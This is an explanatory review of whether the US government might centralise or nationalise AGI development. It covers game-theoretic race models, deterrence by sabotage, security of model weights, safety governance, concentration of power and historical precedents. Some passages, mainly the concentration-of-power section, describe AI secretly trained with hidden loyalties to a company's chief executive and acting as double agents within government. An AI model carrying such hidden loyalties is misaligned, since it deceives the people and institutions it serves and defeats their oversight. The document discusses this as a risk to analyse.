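Many people who expect a race think of it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing no matter what the other does. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. The example below shows the difference, with the payoff to the United States first in each pair and the payoff to China second. Higher numbers are better. The trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's illustrative numbers, and the prisoner's dilemma changes only the payoff for racing alone, from 2 to 12.

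| What the two states do | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |
| US races, China holds back | 2, 0 | 12, 0 |
| China races, US holds back | 0, 2 | 0, 12 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if China holds back, the United States gets 12 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The United States therefore races in either case, and China reasons the same way, so both get 1 when they could have had 10 by both holding back.

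In the trust dilemma, if China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, because winning a race alone still risks war, loss of control and the collapse of democratic government at home. If China races, the United States does better by racing too. The game is therefore stable only when both states hold back or both race, and each state's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

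The payoffs also determine how much the United States would need to trust China. Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's judgement, that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, however. If Washington regarded a Chinese victory as a catastrophe worth −10 instead of 0, it would need to be about 58 per cent confident that China was holding back.

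The case for a national project depends heavily on whether the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, China would race anyway, so an American project sacrifices no cooperation. In a trust dilemma, China would hold back if it expected the United States to do the same, so announcing the project could start a race by persuading China that the United States will race.

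Which game governments are playing depends on what they believe. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Holding back then carries twice the risk, so a government concerned for its survival goes ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building a superintelligence to below 10 per cent would reverse the decision.

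Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see, and would look different from ordinary commercial AI. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learn to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI are more sceptical. Their April 2025 report, *America's Superintelligence Project*, says that no national-security professional they had spoken to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. The Harrises would accept only an agreement that the United States could verify without trusting its rivals, and thought the necessary technology, such as tamper-proof monitoring on chips, was years away.

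### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) oppose an American Manhattan Project for a reason close to Katzke and Futerman's. They expect threats, rather than the agreement Katzke and Futerman hope for, to restrain governments. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They describe the likely project as a desert compound to which Washington would channel AI chips under the Defense Production Act, staffed by top researchers, a large fraction of them Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily observe the compound, and missiles could hit it. They argue that China would not wait for the Americans to dominate it or lose control of the AI, and they expect extreme escalation to be the typical result. In one of their scenarios, the project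 outpaces China but produces no superweapon, and Beijing still condemns the attempt as a severe provocation.

Their alternative is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, a name that echoes nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished, so no state has good reason to try. Rivals would begin with espionage. They might then covertly degrade a training run, by corrupting data or making chips fail more often, before openly launching cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or power supply. They would launch missile strikes on data centres only if those methods failed, and would threaten targets unrelated to AI only as a last step. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage and hard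 to defend. Burying a data centre could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push total costs to several hundred billion dollars.

*Superintelligence Strategy* calls on governments to maintain the MAIM standoff by making the steps of escalation clear to each other, building data centres far from cities, allowing inspections and agreeing not to fortify the sites. Inspections matter because a rival has to be able to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs a consumer chatbot. MAIM rejects a single conspicuous project but still requires a very active state, with spies inside foreign labs and officials who track every shipment of advanced chips.

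The main objection is that sabotage could start the war it is supposed to prevent. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn that such deterrence threatens military escalation. They also doubt that it could stop AI progress permanently, though it might temporarily slow the most advanced projects. They argue that if developers became very good at resisting cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only credible threat left, a situation they consider dangerously unstable.

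The nuclear comparison is also imperfect, because a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas under MAIM a government must judge from incomplete intelligence whether a rival's training run has become intolerable. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves call defining escalation thresholds a "wicked" problem, meaning one with no clear test of success.

### Security of model weights

Forethought thinks that, other things being equal, model weights would be harder to steal from a single project, which would have fewer security systems to defend, more money to spend on them and better access to government protection. But the project's importance could also attract more serious attacks, and earlier. If it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings than several separate labs, which would give spies more ways in. Forethought concludes that one project would probably do more to keep weights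 from less capable attackers than from China, which has the resources to steal them and would have an even stronger motive. If so, centralising would do more to limit the spread of dangerous models to terrorists or small states than to protect the American lead.

The Gladstone report gives the most detailed account of whether a government project could be secured, and its findings are not reassuring. In November 2024 the Harrises toured a large AI data centre, worth about $2 billion, with former special forces operators and intelligence professionals. One operator described an attack, costing less than $20,000, that could destroy a key component. The site's security lead estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The report estimates that fixing the vulnerability would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. Other problems would take years to solve. Chinese factories make many of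 the transformers and power components that American data centres need, and one Taiwanese company makes 70 per cent of the world's baseboard management controllers, the small chips that monitor servers and can give an attacker privileged access to them.

The Harrises also consulted specialists about the highest level on a security scale published by RAND, a US research institute, at which a developer could resist top-priority operations by the most capable intelligence agencies. A security expert who works with frontier labs thought that even the level below would take 18 months to two years and a massive investment. Reaching the top level would almost certainly require new buildings. A project would also have to concentrate its main cluster in one region, because links between distant sites would be too easy to attack. No one the Harrises interviewed thought the cluster could be hidden there.

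Protecting the weights therefore also means protecting the building. If saboteurs disabled the secure site, the project would have to either stop while its rivals caught up or move to a less secure site. The Harrises conclude that defence alone would fail, and that a national project would need to attack and delay Chinese AI efforts from the start. They accept the risk of escalation because they think a private lab close to superintelligence would provoke theft and sabotage anyway.

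The Harrises disagree with MAIM about the vulnerability of data centres. Both reports treat it as a central fact, but Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to preserve it as a source of stability, while the Harrises want Washington to reduce it as quickly as possible. To Beijing, an American project that followed the Harrises' advice would look like an attempt to escape deterrence.

Many of the report's sources are anonymous, and heavy redactions hide the techniques behind its most alarming claims, so outsiders cannot check those claims. The report also provides less support for a government takeover than its title suggests. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists the Harrises consulted doubted that the government could run such a project well day to day. The Harrises suggest that the Department of Energy supervise it and concentrate on security, the chain of command and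 control of the AI systems, while companies do the technical work. They want much of the security work to begin even if there is no national project.

Whether one project is necessary for security therefore depends on whether Washington could protect several labs at once. Forethought sees no reason in principle why it couldn't do so, either by providing strong security or by requiring companies to pay for it. But it says it is not expert in the subject and lists this among the main ways its best guess could be wrong.

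### Safety work

A single project would ease the race between labs. It would also mean fewer developers reaching superintelligence, and so fewer chances for someone to lose control of it. The Harrises add that commercial incentives push companies to cut corners, and that some labs use their policy staff to filter what officials hear from researchers.

On the other side, Katzke and Futerman argue that a state-led race makes loss of control more likely. For superintelligence to bring decisive military advantage, it must improve too quickly for rivals to respond, leaving its developers little time to check whether their methods of control still work. A government afraid of losing might also accept enormous risks. Hendrycks and colleagues write that officials in an AI race might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. They contrast this with the first atomic test, before which some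 scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million.

A badly designed state project might therefore be worse than private competition. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) tries to describe a well-designed one, using interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether centralising is wise or likely. The project she describes would keep measuring how hard it is to make advanced AI behave as intended, plan from the start for what happens after AGI, and remain willing to stop trying to build AGI quickly.

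Her seven safety features begin with the flow of information. Technical teams would report to leaders on a fixed schedule, whenever they scaled up training by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. The labs' own policies offered a starting point. OpenAI tested at every doubling of effective computing power, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. For emergencies she suggests something like CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time to alert the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff could object to a decision through a dissent channel that obliged leaders to resolve the complaint, and a representative would keep the objector anonymous.

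The other features mostly concern who has the authority to act on these reports. Either technical staff or leaders could trigger an emergency pause. At each checkpoint the project would have to make a positive case that continuing was safe. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to refuse permission to train a new model. Auditors and a separate risk-monitoring team would examine the managers' work. A geopolitics division would prepare for stolen weights, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power. The project would also develop technology for verifying international agreements and limit how far AI systems could take over its research.

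These are sensible features, but most depend on political leaders who will tolerate delay. A president who had created the project to beat China might ignore the board, or ask Congress to weaken it. Several would also work in private labs, so they are a reason to centralise only if a centralised project would adopt them more readily. Forethought suspects that good versions of either arrangement are likely to occur in the same circumstances, because both depend heavily on a competent government.

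### Concentration of power

Aschenbrenner feared that a company with superintelligence could overthrow the state. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, explains how a small commercial lead could make this possible. In June 2026 the leading companies were only a few months apart, but if AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a vast gap in ability. Police and soldiers might then need the leading company's AI to defend themselves against that company. If the company had secretly trained the system to obey its chief executive, the AI systems the government used would be double agents. The company might also keep its best system to itself and use it to invent weapons that threatened the US military.

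Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, discusses measures other than nationalisation. One is keeping several companies level with each other, but a close race leaves less time for safety, and officials would struggle to engineer one. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model that they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Someone outside the company would need to verify that it followed both rules. The sales rule could force companies to release dangerous models. Anthropic, for example, limited the release of Mythos because broad access seemed dangerous. A commenter who writes as Linch replied that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that nationalisation would also concentrate power, because the president's officials would decide what values the most advanced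 AI should have.

Forethought's case against a single project rests mainly on this second danger. Competing projects can expose each other's malpractice, and they have to sell good products cheaply, which gives everyone else some share of the new abilities. A single project would lack those pressures and would work much more closely with the government, which could make it easier for a few people to install secret loyalties in the AI and attempt a coup. Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion from the military assumption that superintelligence can defeat any foreign army. If it can, whoever controls it can probably defeat domestic opponents too, so an American victory in the race might destroy the liberal democracy that the race was meant to defend.

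The Harrises favour preparing a national project, but they warn that a political appointee with a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. Their model for preventing this is the nuclear chain of command, in which narrow rules and extra checks govern any authority the president delegates. A superintelligence project would need similar rules about who can instruct the system and how many people must approve a major decision. It would need them early, because AI might automate so much of the staff's work that only a handful of people could still object. They also argue that an unchecked Chinese superintelligence would be worse than an American one, which even an imperfect democracy would have some chance of restraining.

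Cotra and Forethought both start from the premise that a fast improvement in AI could leave one organisation with no effective rival, but they differ over which organisation to worry about. The state already controls the army, the police and the intelligence agencies, so a state monopoly on superintelligence would add to powers that a company would have to acquire. Voters and courts, however, have some control over a government and little over a company. Rules that limit any leader's advantage address both concerns. Forethought suggests that a leading developer could be required to provide cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models that had used a tenth as much effective computing power. A single state project could also limit itself to the initial training and safety testing of models, and leave private firms to adapt them and compete to sell access.

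### Alternatives to a national monopoly

Forethought disputes the claim, sometimes used to defend early centralisation, that centralisation will happen anyway. It argues that rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one, because the market can support two projects if revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies, and officials who want to be heavily involved for national-security reasons can use defence contracts or partnerships with companies instead.

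A single government-led project could include several countries. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes a model based on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The United States would lead the project and make daily decisions, while other member countries would have real influence over a few important ones, with votes weighted by investment. Countries outside the project would still share in the benefits. The arrangement is meant to reduce catastrophic risk compared with a purely American project while remaining acceptable to Washington.

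Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the intelligence explosion is large enough, the first AGI project could become a world government without anyone having planned it. Forethought would therefore prefer a coalition of democracies to own the project under explicitly temporary rules and give other countries credible assurances about their sovereignty. Another paper in the series suggests that when AI passes agreed thresholds, the United States should pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Forethought describes most of this work as unfinished and does not plan to pursue it further. The Intelsat design also leaves Katzke and Futerman's main problem unsolved, because China would have much the same reason to fear a coalition of democracies as to fear the United States alone.

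Bostrom's open global investment model, which leaves AGI to corporations with shareholders in many countries, would avoid a state monopoly. Companies would strengthen their internal governance, and the host government might form a partnership with them. Investors would need protection against expropriation, because foreigners would have little reason to buy shares that Washington might seize. In an introduction to the paper, Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo", though one that existing companies match only imperfectly, and says he doesn't hold it with great conviction. The model is attractive because it relies on familiar property rights, which new international bodies would lack. However, shares would spread profits more widely than control, and a small foreign shareholder could do little about the dangers that worry Cotra.

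### How the size of the lead changes the answer

Several of these arguments depend on the size of the American lead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each either pause or race, with racing assumed to carry a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do and how certain the states are about what it takes to build one.

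When the two states are almost level, they are most tempted to cut corners, and both race unless they fear catastrophe enough. With a larger gap, the leader may prefer to pause because it is likely to win anyway, but the state behind may see its rival's caution as an opportunity and race alone. If both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause whatever the gap. Between these cases, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. A smaller prize for winning and moderate uncertainty about whether either state could succeed both make a joint pause easier. The 15 per cent figure and the all-or-nothing choice are simplifications, so the model is more useful for seeing the direction of each factor's effect than for predicting what Washington or Beijing will do.

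The argument that a single project would make room for caution depends on that project having a long lead. With a short lead, it would face much the same pressure from China that labs now put on each other, and would have less reason to pause. Forethought acknowledges that its pessimism about racing could be wrong if China lacked the computing power to respond, or if the United States merged its labs with surprising efficiency. The Harrises argue that theft can also erase a lead. If China can copy weights and research as soon as American labs produce them, a nominal one-year lead is worth very little, and security has to come before speed.

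A long lead also has dangers. Katzke and Futerman argue that the prospect of an insurmountable American advantage would give rivals a reason to attack. A long lead would also worsen the concentration of power, since a project far ahead of every foreign competitor would face only domestic checks, which Forethought doubts would hold. Cotra's worry depends on the gap between companies and the speed of AI progress. A few months' lead gives a company little power over a state if progress stays gradual, but could give it substantial power if progress becomes very rapid.

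## The Manhattan Project and other historical comparisons

Arguments about incentives can explain why a government might want a single AGI project, but they reveal little about how often governments act on such reasons. The history of earlier technologies provides some evidence of this. Most writers have relied on one case, the atomic bomb, but a few researchers have examined dozens of inventions and counted how many the US government controlled.

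People were overusing the Manhattan Project as a precedent long before they worried about AGI. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) noted that someone called for a new one almost every week, whether for cancer, AIDS or solar power. None of those causes got a secret crash programme under the army, so the many calls for a Manhattan Project for AI are weak evidence that one is coming. The Department of Energy, whose laboratories descend from the wartime project, made its own call on social media in 2025. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* replies to that call and treats the wartime project as a warning about what happens when the state conscripts science.

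### How the bomb and AI differ

The US government was the bomb's only customer, and Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that even the economic value of nuclear energy was unclear in the 1940s. A government that took over a frontier AI lab today would have to decide whether to keep serving the millions of businesses and households that use its products.

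AI has many buyers because it is a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy and has many different applications, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that this difference is one of the main objections to the comparison. Critics also object that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies do most AI research, and that experts disagree about how dangerous AI is.

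The experts also worked in different places. Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* describes how physicists who fled central Europe in the 1930s joined a young generation of Americans in the universities. Once the United States was at war, the government could recruit almost everyone with the relevant skills for one purpose. AI researchers work for rival companies, and many would be appalled to work in a remote laboratory under military secrecy. The historian Niall Ferguson's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds, so there may be few enough of them to gather in one place. But a government would have to persuade them to come or their employers to lend them.

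The financial comparison has changed since 2019, when Martin and Halina argued that only a wealthy state, and probably only one at war, could concentrate funds on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and that no AI project came close. Ferguson now says one limit on the AI race is whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of capital spending over five years. Private money on that scale makes AI look more like the Manhattan Project in size, but it removes one of the main reasons for the state to run AI development.

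The bomb project also had a clear end point. After the Trinity test in New Mexico in July 1945, everyone involved knew they had succeeded. There is no agreed test for AGI, and The Cairo Review expects no moment like Trinity even when AI systems begin to improve themselves. The lack of a clear end point makes a takeover less likely, because officials may never see one event that settles the argument about how serious the technology is. It would also make a takeover harder to end. Aschenbrenner expected companies to return to civilian work once the danger had passed, but without a clear end point there is no obvious date for that.

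The difference in secrecy between the Manhattan Project and AI development is not clear-cut. The basic physics of fission was public before the war, and the project classified the engineering. Zaidi and Dafoe describe AI as more international and more public than nuclear development was, although the leading labs have become more guarded since they wrote. It is also debatable how much the wartime secrecy achieved. In September 1944 the science officials Vannevar Bush and James Conant advised that other countries could catch up within four years. General Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry and high-grade uranium to build a bomb any time soon. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, which surprised most American planners.

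According to Windows On Theory's *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”*, which draws on Richard Rhodes's history, spies probably saved the Soviet programme two years by stealing technical details such as the implosion mechanism, while secrecy about the general idea did nothing to prevent the arms race. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study Hatz summarises, concludes that even security as tight as that of Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, would leave rival AI teams close behind, with very little time for safety research. This weakens Aschenbrenner's claim that the need for security is sufficient reason by itself for a government project, but doesn't defeat it. By Rhodes's estimate, better security would have given the United States another two years, which is a long time in AI.

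### Why the analogy survives

A defender of the comparison can concede nearly all of this, because the forecast depends on how officials behaved. Within three years of Einstein's letter, the government went from no involvement to full control, and that change did not depend on the weapon being made of uranium. If officials came to believe that superintelligence would be a decisive weapon and that China was building it, they would face a similar choice, whatever else AI can be used for.

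Martin and Halina think the Manhattan Project analogy holds in one respect, that many states want AI for military power, as they wanted the bomb. They add that the scientists who built the bomb had little say in its use. In the Franck Report, a group of physicists in Chicago warned that using it would start an arms race and damage American moral authority, but the government used it anyway. This should discourage employees of AI labs who expect to keep some influence after a government takeover.

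One of their objections has also weakened. They argued that the Manhattan Project succeeded because physicists had already done the hard science, leaving an engineering problem, whereas nobody understood the principles of intelligence. Researchers still don't understand those principles well, but labs have since found that larger training runs produce more capable models fairly predictably, so a government that wanted better AI would now know roughly what to buy.

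The best argument against the Manhattan Project analogy is that most of the conditions that made a takeover easy in 1942 are missing today. The United States was in a declared war and feared an enemy bomb programme. There was no existing industry, no private money on the necessary scale, and a pool of experts ready to enlist. A president who wanted an AI project now would have the feared enemy and perhaps little else. The bomb shows that the US government can take over a technology when all these conditions are present, but one case can't show how many of them are necessary.

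Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the comparison more bluntly at Stanford in May 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid* quotes Huang's answer that "there are a billion people with Nvidia GPUs" (the graphics processors that also run AI). Huang said he recommends them to his family but would not recommend atomic bombs to anybody. The same chips run video games, medical imaging and logistics, and he thinks anyone who starts from the premise that they are like bombs cannot reason sensibly about policy.

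Huang has an obvious interest, since he sells the chips and opposes the export controls that the comparison supports. TechSpot reports that he also compared the AI race to the Cold War and the Manhattan Project himself, in an interview with the podcaster Joe Rogan, arguing that technological advances have always created new superpowers. The two remarks are compatible, because a race can matter to national power even if the equipment is ordinary. But civilian use doesn't settle the question of control, since uranium also fuels power stations and governments control it closely. Huang's point about the billion users is stronger, because a state can guard a few enrichment plants far more easily than it can supervise everyone with a graphics card. That makes state control of the chips already in use unlikely, but it is weaker evidence about a handful of frontier models trained in a few very large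 data centres.

The Cairo Review interprets Huang's objection as a warning that comparing AI to nuclear weapons could be self-fulfilling. When the heads of American labs make this comparison, they strengthen the case for exceptional state powers over their products. Officials in Beijing, who already assume that the labs and Washington work together, may also take it as a statement of American intentions. Hatz views the comparison more favourably. She finds that it can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it gives people a vocabulary for strategic problems and lets them discuss ambitious proposals that would otherwise sound absurd. Discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also useful.

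### Railways, rubber and aircraft

In some respects, three other American mobilisations are better comparisons for AI than the Manhattan Project, because private companies already had the expertise or the customers.

In April 1917, days after the United States entered the First World War, railway executives promised to run their competing lines as one system. But by December loaded wagons had jammed the routes to the Atlantic ports. Antitrust law discouraged the companies from pooling their traffic, and federal regulators had held down the rates that might have paid for more equipment. President Wilson took control of the network at the end of the month, using a power that Congress had granted the year before. Shareholders kept their shares, the government paid the companies rent based on their past earnings, and Treasury Secretary William McAdoo ran the lines. The government returned the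 lines to the companies in March 1920, after Congress declined to adopt a union-backed plan for permanent public ownership.

The railways show that a government can take over an industry even when it has millions of private customers. The order of events may also be relevant to AI. A voluntary arrangement came first, and the government stepped in eight months later, when the arrangement had visibly failed. But the railways had to move freight, which people already knew how to do, while a government that took over an AI lab would need its researchers to keep inventing.

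Synthetic rubber required some invention. Japan's conquest of South-East Asia in early 1942 cut off about 90 per cent of the American rubber supply. The US government paid roughly $700 million for about fifty factories and owned them, while rubber, oil and chemical companies ran them and shared their patents and research. Output rose from a few thousand tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1945, and the government sold the factories to private firms in 1955. This resembles Hammond's proposal for government-owned data centres in which companies would train the riskiest models. But the motive was different, because private firms had good reason not to build rubber factories that might be worthless once cheap natural rubber returned, whereas AI companies are competing to build data centres with their investors' money.

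The US government became the aircraft industry's dominant customer without taking over the firms. In May 1940, more than eighteen months before Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt asked for the capacity to build 50,000 planes a year, and in 1944 American factories built about 96,000. The government financed most of the new factories, while Boeing, Douglas and the others stayed private and designed the planes. This is close to what Aschenbrenner says he has in mind. Of the three cases, only this one began while the United States was at peace, although Europe was already at war. The arrangement depended on the government buying nearly everything the industry made. AI companies sell most of their output to other customers, so a defence contract gives Washington much less leverage over them.

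Outside war, the United States has usually regulated new technologies and left them in private hands. Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better model for AI than the bomb. The grid grew piecemeal in the private sector amid disputes over who should control it, and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. Ferguson points to nuclear power, where every utility in the country joined an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. He also points to aviation, where private organisations do much of the safety work and a federal agency enforces the rules. Ferguson cites Andy Hall's list of what makes such systems work: independent experts, consequences for staying out, broad participation, and regulators, insurers or courts that can back up the judgments. The voluntary testing scheme of June 2026 has no formal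 penalty for staying out. If the grid and the reactors are the right precedents, a serious AI accident would probably lead to a compulsory version of that scheme rather than a state-owned lab.

### What the Baruch Plan suggests

In 1945 only the United States had the atomic bomb, and its leaders briefly considered giving up that monopoly. A State Department report of March 1946, written largely by scientists, proposed a United Nations authority that would own the world's fissionable raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear activities. That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a harsher version, which Los Alamos National Laboratory describes as the first formal American proposal for international control of nuclear energy. He removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters, threatened violators with "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", left mining and refining to private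 industry, and wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States gave up anything. The Soviet Union responded with a plan to destroy all atomic weapons within three months and keep the veto. In December ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the Baruch Plan would have failed however skilfully anyone had negotiated. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed secrets that Stalin considered vital, and any sequence of stages would have favoured one side. Stalin had already committed himself to building a bomb, and many American officials expected the United States to stay ahead for years. Domestic politics made agreement harder. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and the scientists who supported international control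 spent much of 1946 fighting over who would run atomic energy at home.

Zaidi and Dafoe argue from this episode that a spectacular new technology, combined with a crisis in international politics, can turn proposals that would normally seem naive into official policy. That should raise the probability of drastic state action on AI after a shock. But support for the proposals was shallow, and much of it disappeared when the first offer failed. The episode also suggests that states are reluctant to give up a decisive technology, which casts some doubt on Forethought's hope that an American-led AGI project could operate under explicitly temporary rules.

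RAND researchers cited by Hatz blame the plan's terms. They think the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted fewer nuclear states. By that reasoning, China would reject any AI agreement that locked in an American lead. Zaidi and Dafoe add that AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear weapons and that its military value has no obvious ceiling, whereas a state with enough bombs to survive an attack and strike back gains little from more.

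Campaigners draw a more hopeful lesson. Rufo Guerreschi leads the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which is trying to persuade people close to President Trump that he should co-lead a treaty with China. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes instead that one powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, which is roughly what the International Atomic Energy Agency has provided since 1957. The historical record fits this view better. But Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the episode is a single case, and that its details are more informative than its outcome.

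### Counting past cases

A forecaster can avoid relying on one famous example by calculating a base rate, which is how often something happened in comparable past cases. One researcher did this with a list of 27.5 important innovations from 1886 to 2023 that Bill Anderson-Samways had compiled. The list includes general-purpose technologies, ambitious scientific goals, and inventions with both civilian and military uses. The US government counts as controlling an innovation if, just before completion, it could make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. Cases with several inventors get fractional scores, so the electronic computer scores 0.33.

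| Group of innovations | Cases | Controlled by the US government | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| War or cold war | 15.5 | 5.37 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.33 | 19% |
| High-cost (over $1 billion in today's terms) | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Lower-cost | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The cost figures are scaled to the size of the economy at the time. Because AGI will probably be expensive, the researcher suggests counting each high-cost case three times. The eight high-cost cases then count as 24, and the three that the government controlled count as nine. Adding the lower-cost cases gives 9 + 4.7 = 13.7 controlled innovations out of 24 + 19.5 = 43.5, or about 31 per cent. The factor of three is a judgement, but it has little effect on the result, since excluding the lower-cost cases altogether would only raise the rate to 38 per cent.

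War matters more, and the researcher's illustrative rate of government control is 30 per cent if the United States and China spend the next ten years in a cold war, against 20 per cent if the decade is peaceful. But "war or cold war" covers nearly everything from 1914 to about 1990, so something else about those decades might explain the difference. The most obvious explanation is that Washington did more of the world's research then. Its share of research spending among seven large economies fell from about 52 per cent in 1961 to 39 per cent in 2020, but the researcher found no clear decline over time in the government's control of innovations.

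The labels are open to dispute. One reader objected to the aeroplane's score of zero because Boeing, Lockheed and Grumman all worked for the government during the Second World War. The reader also objected to the zero for decoding the human genome, which the government started, largely funded and directed. The researcher replied that the aeroplane's score refers to the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation when they invented it. The reader answered that, by the same reasoning, AI is already a private invention, because the pioneers of neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s had little government involvement. Changing the aeroplane and genome scores from zero to one would raise the total to 9.7 out of 27.5, or 35 per cent. Of the researcher's own adjustments, only the one for peacetime has a larger effect.

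The government had almost no part in inventing the aeroplane but a dominant part in mass-producing it forty years later. A forecaster has to decide which stage AGI resembles. Better data would not settle that question, and the researcher admits that the answer is unclear.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, built the second dataset for the workshop described in *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*. It contains 35 American innovations in five reference classes, which are sets of past cases that share some feature with AGI. It uses the workshop's stricter test of whether the government led the project.

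| Reference class | How IAPS chose the cases | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | Cost more than 0.1% of US GDP | 78% |
| Ambitious science and engineering | A serious field was explicitly trying to build it | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | Both beneficial and harmful applications | 57% |
| General-purpose technologies | Many uses and effects across the economy | 40% |
| Past AI developments | Historically significant US models with over 1,000 citations | 23% |

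AGI plausibly belongs in all five classes, so a forecaster's estimate depends largely on which one they choose. Someone who thinks of AGI as a huge and expensive undertaking starts with a 78 per cent chance of government leadership, while someone who thinks of it as the next AI model starts with 23 per cent. The average of the five is 52 per cent. IAPS also made a tool that estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the chance of government leadership. With every class weighted equally, the tool gives 59 per cent, with a wide 90 per cent interval of 21 to 88 per cent.

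Surprisingly, the stricter test gives the higher rates, probably in large part because the two lists leave out different cases. IAPS removed technologies that were not purely American, including the steam engine, the automobile, antibiotics and the human genome. The other list keeps the automobile, a German invention, and scores it as a case that the US government did not control. Removing foreign inventions makes sense if the question is who will lead the project if AGI first appears in the United States. The 28 per cent figure applies to a broader question, in which the first AGI might be Chinese or British, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

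The datasets also differ on the form that control takes. In the first, contractors completed only 22 per cent of the government-controlled innovations, and government employees completed the rest. IAPS found that consortia and private contracts were the most common forms. The difference may again be due to labelling, since the first dataset counts Manhattan Project workers as government employees even if they had other affiliations.

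The megaproject class is the most questionable. IAPS included it because governments can afford projects that no company can. That reasoning was sound for most of the twentieth century but is much weaker for AI, where private firms already spend more than 0.1 per cent of GDP. Without megaprojects, the average falls to 46 per cent. The low figure for past AI is also questionable, because most of those models were cheap and had little military value, so governments had no particular reason to lead their development.

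## What US law allows the government to do

Congress authorised Wilson's takeover of the railways in advance, but no statute plainly gives a president the same power over AI labs. A president who wanted control of AGI development would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote to deal with steel shortages, arms exports and foreign spies, or ask Congress for a new law.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 survey, covers about a dozen of these laws. It concludes that the executive would almost certainly need new legislation to create a full licensing system for AI chips and for the training and release of frontier models, though several existing laws could do part of the job. The government has since used some of those laws more boldly than the survey predicted.

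### The Defense Production Act

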